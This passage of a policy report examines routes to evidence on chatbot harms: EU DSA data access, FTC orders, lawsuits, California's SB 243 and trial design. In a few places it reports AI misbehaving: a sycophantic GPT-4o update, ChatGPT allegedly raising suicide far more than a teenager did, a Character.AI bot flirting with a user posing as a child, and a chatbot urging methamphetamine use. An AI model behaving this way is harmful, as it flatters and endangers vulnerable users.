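80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days, or 29 weeks

The two 15-day periods add about four weeks, bringing the total to nearly eight months, excluding any extension by the regulator or lawsuit. Matheson, an Irish law firm, advises companies that if they think the researcher is entitled to nothing, they may have to challenge the request in court soon after receiving it.

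The regulator also chooses how researchers see the data. It can have the company send them a copy, or require them to work in a secure room run by the company or someone else. The company can't restrict which analysis software they use unless the request says it can. Commercial concerns can justify tighter security but are not automatic grounds for refusal.

### What the law could open up at OpenAI

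The delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request. Several would be very useful for studying chatbots, including individual users' engagement histories, logs of changes to moderation systems, and A/B test results. A researcher could ask for the full results of a test like the one OpenAI ran on its sycophantic update in April 2025. Companies must also supply documents such as codebooks and changelogs, which could show which version of GPT-4o a user was talking to on a given day.

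Companies must publish catalogues describing the data they hold, though researchers can also request data that a catalogue omits. The catalogues partly solve a problem that the academics working with Meta had in 2020, when they didn't ask for useful data because they didn't know it existed. However, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the existing catalogues as superficial.

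Researchers also can't use Article 40 to make a company collect data it doesn't already have. If OpenAI has never asked users how lonely they are, it can truthfully say it has no such data. The law may therefore discourage companies from investigating, although the DSA separately requires very large services to assess their risks every year.

### ChatGPT's designation

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation gives OpenAI extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to mental wellbeing. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and could be fined up to 6% of its global annual revenue if it doesn't.

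ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of EU users of its search function at 159.1 million, three and a half times the minimum for the rules to apply.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a "platform", like Facebook or Reddit, instead of a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that this might have helped OpenAI, because laws on platforms generally protect them from liability for material their users upload. Applying that idea to a chatbot would suggest that its replies are somebody else's content.

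Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will probably decide on requests for ChatGPT data because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. If researchers apply at the start of January and OpenAI uses every chance to object, they could wait until late summer 2027.

### Does the law cover ordinary conversation?

If the designation covers only search, vetted researchers may be able to study which clinics ChatGPT recommends. They may not be able to study most conversations about loneliness, because most people who discuss their loneliness with ChatGPT are not searching the web.

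Those who favour a narrow reading can point to the user figures OpenAI publishes for the EU, which a company spokesperson said count only the use of ChatGPT for search, PYMNTS reports. The legal scholar Joan Barata told Tech Policy Press in 2025, before the designation, that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that treating the whole product as a search engine would distort the term's meaning. There is also a precedent in Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking features and not for its private messages, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, writes that the rules should, for example, apply when someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

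Supporters of a broader reading start from how ChatGPT works. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not dispute that. The DSA also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. Months earlier, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for defining a search engine by what it does for users, even if it writes an answer instead of listing links.

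The broad reading seems more sensible. Suppose a teenager spends two hours telling ChatGPT that she feels worthless and halfway through asks when a clinic opens. ChatGPT looks up the opening hours and then returns to the conversation. Under the narrow reading, the law would cover only that exchange, and not the rest of a conversation that may have harmed her. The comparison with Snapchat is also imperfect, because other people write the messages on Snapchat, while the same OpenAI model writes ChatGPT's replies whether or not it searches the web.

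But a court might not adopt this reading, even though it is sensible. OpenAI could argue that the Commission counted only search users when it applied the 45 million threshold and so can regulate only search. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance before January. Otherwise, the first researcher to request ordinary conversations may have to wait for a legal dispute to end.

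### When the data are private conversations

Even if the DSA covers chat, it doesn't define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that this omission helps companies, which tend to interpret the word as anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. But a psychiatrist who wants to know whether ChatGPT introduced a delusion or repeated it has to read the conversation.

The delegated act gives companies a legal basis for handing over the personal data in an approved request, including sensitive information about health, so European privacy law does not rule out sharing it. OpenAI has told economists that it won't share conversations under any circumstances, but under Article 40 the regulator decides. Researchers still have to show that less intrusive data would not be enough, so they would probably do better to ask first for counts, safety flags or test results, and then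 for a small set of conversations that the counts can't explain.

OpenAI could also object that some conversations no longer exist, because it normally erases deleted chats within 30 days.

The right to public data is much less useful for chatbots than for social media, because almost nothing that people tell ChatGPT is public. Researchers might obtain conversations that users have shared through public links, or descriptions of custom chatbots that users have published. They could also argue that any reply ChatGPT would give to a stranger is publicly accessible, which would help people who test chatbots from the outside. No regulator appears to have ruled on this.

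The DSA will make some evidence public without an application. OpenAI must publish a searchable record of the ads it shows and the main criteria used to target them. It began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before its designation. Advertisers can give hints about the conversations where they want their ads to appear, and Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should have to publish these hints with each ad. People could then see whether a company had asked for its ads to appear beside conversations about illness or trouble at home. OpenAI may reply that the law covers ads aimed at groups of people, not at topics.

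OpenAI will also have to publish its risk assessments and its outside auditors' reports, though it can remove confidential parts. The first services covered by these rules finished their assessments in August 2023 and published them about 15 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's first assessment in spring 2028.

### The first year of applications

The early record on other services is discouraging. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how the Irish regulator rejected their application for TikTok data to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied on the day the portal opened, and two of them had already taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work.

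The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after around 80 working days. The application failed five of the seven criteria. All the team members worked full time at Dutch universities, but they had not proved that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator. The regulator also wanted more information on their independence from commercial interests, data security, choice of data and dates, and publication plans.

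Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal filing that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is good advice, but it favours large universities and could exclude a small team with a better research question. They had also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance, so later applicants should find the process somewhat easier.

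Approvals had not followed by the autumn:

- On 19 May 2026, the Commission, national regulators and companies met to discuss the new system. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) put the number of applications at 49. A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*.
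- On 16 September, Weller told a conference that regulators had still not approved any application. That was almost eleven months after the portal opened.
- In December, the Irish regulator put a third version of its guidance online. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

(Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, which it filed in the first week.)

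A slow start is understandable because the procedure is new and carries serious privacy risks, and a badly justified approval could be overturned in court and damage the whole system. But much of the work falls on one regulator in a small country, Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) reported that it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, and ChatGPT will probably add to its workload.

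Requests for public data go straight to the companies and have had mixed results. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises findings by Weizenbaum Institute researchers who track these requests. Of the applications they tracked, X had rejected about three quarters, while TikTok had approved about three quarters. Some companies refused for reasons the law does not allow, and the data they did provide were sometimes incomplete. These rates depend partly on who applied and who chose to report the outcome, but a gap this wide suggests that the company's attitude matters more than the quality of the applications.

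The Commission can punish companies that refuse. It opened a case against X in December 2023, announced preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for three violations, one of which was blocking researchers from public data. The Commission has also accepted binding promises from AliExpress, and in October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. The case against X took two years, and OpenAI might replace the model a researcher wanted to study several times in that period.

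The law also leaves large gaps. Claude and Character.AI are not on the Commission's list, so researchers can't use Article 40 to compare them with ChatGPT. Companion apps may never reach 45 million users in the EU, even if they are riskier for each user.

### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US government can demand evidence from companies much more easily than researchers can. On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram and its owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic and the maker of Replika were not among them.

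The FTC used its section 6(b) power, which lets it demand written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they approve chatbot characters, how they make money from engagement and what they do with the personal information in conversations. Companies are legally required to respond to the FTC, but they can decline to answer the same questions from an academic.

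The public may wait a long time to learn the answers. The FTC must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so it normally publishes a general report instead of the companies' replies. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published one on chatbots. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, mostly without saying which company did what. A chatbot report that took as long would come out in mid-2029.

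The FTC may use the answers sooner if it investigates one of the companies. That would help users, but outside researchers would still have nothing to analyse.

### American bills and British powers

Congress has considered a law closer to Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators proposed in 2021 and again in 2023, would have required social media companies to supply data for research projects that the National Science Foundation approved. It would also have given legal protection to researchers who collected public data. Congress did not pass the bill. It was written for sites where people share content with one another, so it might not have covered chatbots without changes.

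Any such law would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges objected that the law would make companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring counts or existing records would probably be easier to defend.

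A California law signed in October 2025 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will post the figures online, whereas most other routes don't provide regular public data. The figures will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the chatbot had become better at detecting it.

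In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules requiring online services to share information with independent researchers. In July 2025, the communications regulator, Ofcom, set out three broad options for giving researchers access: clarify the existing law, give a regulator new powers to grant access, or set up an independent body to manage it.

The power has no effect until ministers use it. Boutopoulou (2026) was still arguing for access in September 2026, in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Britain expects Meta to extend the protections from its American settlement to British teenagers, and Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether they work. Boutopoulou led a publicly funded team's report on the subject, so this is an advocate's view, but the question is fair. Britain may also face the same dispute over chat as the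 EU. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share content, which leaves it unclear whether the Act covers private conversations with a companion chatbot.

When a coroner in Britain investigates a child's death, Ofcom can already require a regulated service to keep and hand over records of how the child used it. Parents had campaigned for this power after spending years trying to get such records from social media companies.

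### The Raine case

A lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed in California in August 2025 made public parts of his conversations with ChatGPT, along with figures that few outsiders had seen for any user. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and scored 23 of them at 90% confidence or higher. His parents also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did.

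If these figures are right, OpenAI's classifier flagged a suicidal teenager's messages hundreds of times while the conversation continued. OpenAI can't solve that problem by improving detection.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. Both sides' claims could be accurate, since ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The public can't properly judge these claims without the transcripts, but publishing them would be a serious invasion of a dead teenager's privacy.

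Through discovery, the parents' lawyers can demand evidence that the family could not find on its own, such as internal memos, test results and messages about decisions to release a model, as lawyers did in the cases against Meta. OpenAI can also demand evidence from the family. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company's lawyers had asked for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs and eulogies. Other families may reasonably decide not to sue if they could face similar requests. Evidence from lawsuits therefore comes disproportionately from people who can bear the process and whose cases lawyers think they can win.

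### Twenty million conversations

The largest known release of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders came from copyright lawsuits, not cases about mental health. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers eventually accepted.

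OpenAI then resisted handing over complete conversations. It argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case and proposed searching for the relevant ones itself. In November 2025, a judge ordered the company to provide the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered that removing those details, the sample's limited size and a court order restricting who could see it sufficiently protected users' privacy.

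The reasoning is partly convincing. Removing names does little to protect privacy in a long conversation, but sharing conversations with a few lawyers and experts who face punishment for misuse is much less risky than letting the public download them. An academic in a secure room would work under similar restrictions. OpenAI has now had to prepare 20 million conversations, so it will find it harder to argue that sharing them with anyone is impossible.

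The case also reduced users' privacy. From May to September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep many conversations that users had deleted, because they might contain evidence. Users had no practical say in this, even if the chats were about something as private as an affair or an illness.

These conversations would be very useful for research on harm. If one in 2,000 contained signs of suicidal thoughts, the sample would include about 10,000 such conversations, chosen at random rather than by volunteers. But the lawyers may use them only for the copyright case, so a lawyer who noticed a pattern of dangerous replies could not simply publish it. The sample also dates from December 2022 to November 2024, before the sycophantic update. And random conversations would not show how one person changed over several months.

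### What each route yields

| Route | What it can yield | Who sees it | Speed | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vetted access | Internal records, test results and perhaps conversations | Approved researchers | No approvals by mid-September 2026 | Researchers' findings |
| EU public data | Whatever anyone can see on the service | Researchers who meet the conditions | Depends on the company | Researchers' findings |
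| EU risk reports | The company's assessment and an audit | Regulators | About 15 months for the first services | Most of the reports |
| FTC orders | Written answers about testing and monitoring | The FTC | Almost four years to the last comparable report | A general report, if any |
| British powers | Depends on rules that ministers make | Researchers, under those rules | Unknown | Unknown |
| The Raine case | One user's conversations and OpenAI's internal documents | The two sides and the court | First details on the day of filing, the rest perhaps years later | Court filings and evidence shown at a trial |
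| The copyright case | 20 million conversations | Lawyers and their experts | About two years | Arguments about copyright |

In theory, EU vetted access is the best of these for studying emotional harm, because researchers choose the question and must publish their findings. But lawyers in a dispute over newspaper articles obtained millions of conversations before any academic had obtained one through Article 40. Courts have centuries of experience making unwilling parties hand over evidence, and judges can punish refusal quickly, while regulators are still learning how to enforce access.

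Lawsuits are a poor way to get evidence because courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and companies can often settle before a trial makes the evidence public. The 1998 tobacco settlement, which closed the industry's research council, also required the companies to put millions of internal documents online, and researchers still use them. States that settle with a chatbot company could ask it to publish its internal documents too, with users' conversations removed.

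## How research has led to limits on products

Evidence about a chatbot protects people only if someone acts on it. The company can change its product, legislators or regulators can restrict it, a court can order the company to pay damages, or parents and customers can stop using it. In most cases so far, deaths, lawsuits and journalism created the pressure to act, while research had more influence on the content of the new rules.

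A restriction that comes a month after a study may have nothing to do with it, so it is easy to give research too much credit. The study's influence is more certain if the people who imposed the restriction cite the study, or if they fix a fault that only the study had reported.

| Case | What set it off | Who produced that evidence | Time taken | Effect measured afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
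| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s (November 2025) | Lawsuits, news reports, regulators' questions | Families and journalists | 13 months from the first lawsuit over a death | No published study of the effect on teenagers |
| ChatGPT's parental controls (September 2025) | Probably the Raine lawsuit, at least in part | The family | About five weeks from the lawsuit | Outside tests, but no figures on how many families use them |
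| ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | OpenAI cites developmental science, experts and its own tests | Mostly OpenAI and its advisers | About a year from the lawsuit | Outside tests of replies, not of teenagers' wellbeing |
| California's SB 243 (signed October 2025) | Deaths, news reports and some research | Families, journalists, academics and an AI company | Nine months from introduction to signature | First company reports due from July 2027 |
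| Federal GUARD Act | Children's deaths and injuries | Families | Six months to pass a committee, not yet law | Nothing to measure yet |
| EU KIDS Act | A report by a special panel on child safety | The panel | Proposed September 2026, adoption not expected before 2028 | Nothing to measure yet |
| State attorneys general's suits against OpenAI | Alleged harm to users and misleading safety claims | The states | Filed June and October 2026, undecided | Nothing to measure yet |

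### Character.AI's ban

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited these users to two hours of such chats a day and gradually lowered the limit. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes the lawsuits behind the decision. One concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 minutes after messaging one of the company's chatbots. In a statement that Boyle quotes on the website Movieguide, the company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

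Some of that journalism used the same methods as academic tests. A reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her. Character.AI later took down several bots that the Bureau had flagged. The removals are clearly linked to the reporting, but they are a much smaller step than banning teenagers from open-ended chat.

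The ban may also have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that losing the chatbots could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public warning. The company said it had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and offered users lists of other forums and mental health resources. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes accounts from users who had lost a way of coping. Some of them supported stronger protection for minors but wanted time to adjust. These accounts show that the loss hurt some people, but not how many it hurt or helped.

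Character.AI phased out the chats for teenagers over four weeks, so it could have tested the ban's effects by choosing at random which teenagers lost access first and asking all of them about their sleep, mood and friendships. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The ban may also have missed many teenagers. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age checks as weak and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get access.

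### OpenAI's changes for teenagers

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT at the end of September 2025, about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*, parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours, switch off memory or voice, and receive alerts about serious risks. The lawsuit probably hastened the launch, but OpenAI had probably started work earlier, because five weeks is a short time to design and build these features.

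OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that Study Mode, which guides pupils through a problem, draws on evidence that people remember more when they recall and explain material themselves. It describes the basis for ChatGPT's emotional safeguards more generally, as developmental science, expert advice and OpenAI's own testing. Readers therefore can't tell which findings, if any, led to the rule that ChatGPT should not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally.

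OpenAI now includes tests for under-18s in the safety reports it publishes with new models. The areas it lists include self-harm, eating disorders and violence, but not emotional dependence. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, also point out that teenagers can make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot made adults more attached to it without improving their wellbeing. If OpenAI has good evidence that its warmth setting is harmless, it should publish that evidence.

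Torney and Radesky, who wrote for the Common Sense Media institute that later tested the product, also wanted to know how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Only OpenAI can fully answer these questions. The institute's tests led to one documented change, when OpenAI disclosed the three-hour delay in parental alerts on its help page.

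OpenAI let its own researchers' proposals for break reminders lapse for months, but it responded within days to users' complaints about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Complaints bring quick changes when a fault is obvious to millions of people, but they are unlikely to reveal that a product people enjoy is slowly making them lonelier.

Parents have probably had more influence as campaigners and plaintiffs than as customers. Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

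### What California's law lost

Two state senators introduced SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, in January 2025. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, cited the death of a teenager in Florida as a reason for the bill. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* notes that it attracted more attention after two later events, Adam Raine's death and the leak of Meta documents about chatbots having "romantic" conversations with children.

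*SB 243* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a chatbot bill, shows what research legislators were given. Much of the analysis describes deaths and news stories, but it also cites a 2023 paper on sycophancy led by researchers at Anthropic, and a study in which a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Trade groups wanted the bill to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee rejected this partly because sycophancy affects those products too. Research, including Anthropic's, therefore contributed to the argument for a broader law.

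The committee handled some other research less well. It took its figures on loneliness from a magazine article and described what was apparently OpenAI's joint trial with MIT as a "survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users". Legislators who relied on this summary would not have learned that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), dropped or narrowed several requirements that would have produced better evidence:

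| | Version of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must count | How often they detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often they referred users to crisis services |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Tactics to increase use | Reasonable steps to prevent them | No rule |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | For everyone, at least every three hours | Every three hours for known minors, and a notice to others only if they could mistake it for a person |

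The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did. The second count that legislators dropped could have shown whether that was unusual. The law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but not to report the results.

The trade groups had argued that the audits and reports would cost a lot without making users much safer. The overlap between their objections and the changes suggests that lobbying mattered, though legislators may have had other reasons. Tech Oversight California had supported the July version. By October, it and Common Sense Media opposed the bill because of its "industry-friendly exemptions", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). CalMatters (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign another bill, AB 1064, which child advocates considered stronger.

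Other states have moved quickly. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including SB 243, and gives high-profile incidents as a common motive. Companies are still trying to influence the details. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies want the rules to exempt some of their main products.

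### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). In October the bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote, SmarterArticles reported.

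The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) states that AI chatbots expose children to grooming, addiction and self-harm, but cites no studies. Bills often cite none, so this is weak evidence that senators ignored research. The original bill would have required an account and an age check for every chatbot, but the committee narrowed the requirement to AI companions. Civil liberties and privacy groups still consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

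The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, after a report by its special panel on child safety online. According to *European Digital Compliance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act would cover AI companions and general chatbots as well as social media. Companies would have to guard against designs likely to create emotional dependence, limit how they use earlier conversations, and test their products for child safety. The testing requirement could be very valuable, because regulators would not have to wait for a death or a leak to learn about a fault. But the chatbots that European children use today will probably have been replaced long before the rules take effect.

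### The states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

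In a case about misleading claims, what OpenAI's researchers knew could matter as much as outside studies. The states could use discovery to compare OpenAI's internal test results with its public statements, as they did with Meta. The process may be slow, since the main group of states sued Meta nearly three years before the August 2026 settlement.

Companies often act before a court rules. Character.AI announced its ban before any jury had decided a case against it, and the verdict against Meta in March 2026 has given other companies another reason to worry. But a company that fears lawsuits may choose the change that is easiest to defend in court, which isn't always the one that helps users most.

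### Models change faster than trials

Suppose researchers want to follow teenagers for a year. They might need three months to win a grant, three for ethics approval, three to recruit participants, twelve to follow them and three to analyse the results, for a total of two years. If the chatbot changed as often as GPT-4o did in its first year, it would have about ten major updates in that time, five of them while the participants were using it.

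Such a trial would still provide important evidence of how a year of ordinary use affects people. However, it could not show which version of the product helped or hurt them, and the company could reply that it had since fixed the problem. Reporting required by law is also slow. Some of the crisis referrals counted in the first SB 243 reports will be 18 months old when the reports arrive.

Recruiting a cohort in advance and questioning it every month would remove some of the delay, up to nine months in the example, and let researchers compare answers from before and after an update. But if everyone got the update on the same day, its effects would be hard to separate from those of exams and holidays, which also change teenagers' moods.

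A staged release solves that problem by giving the new version to a random group first. OpenAI already does this in its A/B tests, and could extend some of them to two months and measure users' sleep or loneliness. With a billion weekly users, it could also study rare harms. It would need about 1.1 million people in each of two groups, or roughly 0.2% of its users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.165% in the weekly share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

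Even the results of this test could be misleading, because people may tell a warmer chatbot more about their suicidal thoughts without having more of them. The company would also need to question some of the users. A staged release also makes most people wait for the new version, which is a drawback if that version is safer.

Repeating the same simulated conversations with every version is much faster and could take only days. The results would be more useful if researchers first checked, in a few long trials, that the versions with better scores were also better for people. A large American trial showed the need for such checks in medicine in 1989, when it found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also increased deaths. A chatbot could similarly score well for recommending hotlines while its users became more isolated.

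Researchers can also study features that outlast individual models, such as memory, break reminders and a warm manner. A finding about memory in a 2026 model might well hold for models in 2028, though researchers would need to check.

### How far drug safety is a model

A drug company has to test a new drug in the laboratory and then in people, usually starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. The regulator examines the data and can inspect the trial sites before approving the drug for particular uses. Even large trials miss rare side effects, so monitoring continues after approval. In the United States, companies must report any serious, unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning about it, and doctors and patients can also send in reports. The regulator can then require another study, strengthen the warnings or seek to remove the drug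 from sale.

General-purpose chatbots do not go through any of this, although many people use them for mental health support. NPR points out that companies do not market them as health technology and regulators do not treat them that way.

Applying the whole drug-testing system to chatbots would work badly. A drug's formula stays the same for years, so a trial from 2020 still applies to the pill a patient takes today. If a chatbot company needed a year of trials for every update, it might leave known faults in place to avoid starting again. A drug also has a specific purpose and dose, which makes it easier to weigh its benefits against its risks. The same chatbot may help one teenager with algebra and encourage another's eating disorder. Drug trials can also use a placebo, which would be hard in a chatbot trial because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

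Monitoring after release would transfer better to chatbots, and could in one respect work better than it does for drugs, because a chatbot company has a record of every conversation while a drug company doesn't know who took its pills. The chatbot company could report serious cases within days, and inspectors could check its classifiers and search a sample of conversations for cases it had missed. Companies would learn of many deaths only if families or doctors told them, so families and doctors would also need a simple way to report them.

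Tests before release could be shorter and limited to the biggest risks. A company might have to run standard simulated conversations for every major update, but run a staged trial only when it adds something like long-term memory or a companion for teenagers.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

People who want early action argue that waiting for proof would repeat the mistakes made with social media. The possible harms include suicide, children cannot properly judge the risks, and the companies hold much of the evidence needed to settle the matter. If regulators acted only on conclusive findings, a company could delay regulation by not doing any research. Some people want more than safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) predicted that the launch would revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all.

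In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users and legal time limits, arguing that they would cut children off from useful tools without addressing the actual risks. Ambrose wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies. But Ambrose agrees with supporters of these measures that regulation is clearly needed, citing recent suicides, and recommends better parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide and more money for research.

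Ambrose's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is less convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues found in an experiment that sycophancy made people less satisfied with their real social lives, which is better evidence than there is for most of the proposed restrictions.

How much evidence is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a kind of chatbot does teenagers more harm than good. A ban makes sense on average if:

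*p* × (harm prevented) > (1 − *p*) × (benefit lost)

If the harm would be four times as large as the benefit, a ban is worthwhile once the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If the two are equal, *p* has to exceed 50%. A break reminder barely inconveniences users, so the harm prevented might be 20 times the benefit lost, and a 5% chance of harm would be enough to justify it. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the harms and benefits, not about the studies. Someone thinking of Sewell Setzer will rate the harm very high, while the support will matter more to someone thinking of a bullied teenager with nobody else to talk to.

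A well-meant restriction can also go wrong. In 2004, the US drug regulator put its strongest warning on antidepressants for children and teenagers. It had analysed 24 trials with more than 4,400 patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those who took the drugs and 2% of those who took a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide. In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues reported that fewer young people took antidepressants after the warnings, and that poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a measure of suicide attempts, rose by about a fifth among adolescents. Other researchers objected that this was a poor measure. Experts still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm, even though the regulator had far better evidence than anyone has about chatbots.

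Early signs are enough to justify inexpensive safeguards that are easy to reverse. Companies don't need a year-long trial before they stop companion apps from making teenagers feel guilty for saying goodbye. Banning all teenagers from a chatbot requires stronger evidence, or at least a plan to collect it. Legislators could make a ban expire after three years unless they renew it, and pay researchers to follow teenagers, starting before the ban takes effect. They could also compare states that adopt a ban at different times, though this would fail if companies changed their products nationwide at once.
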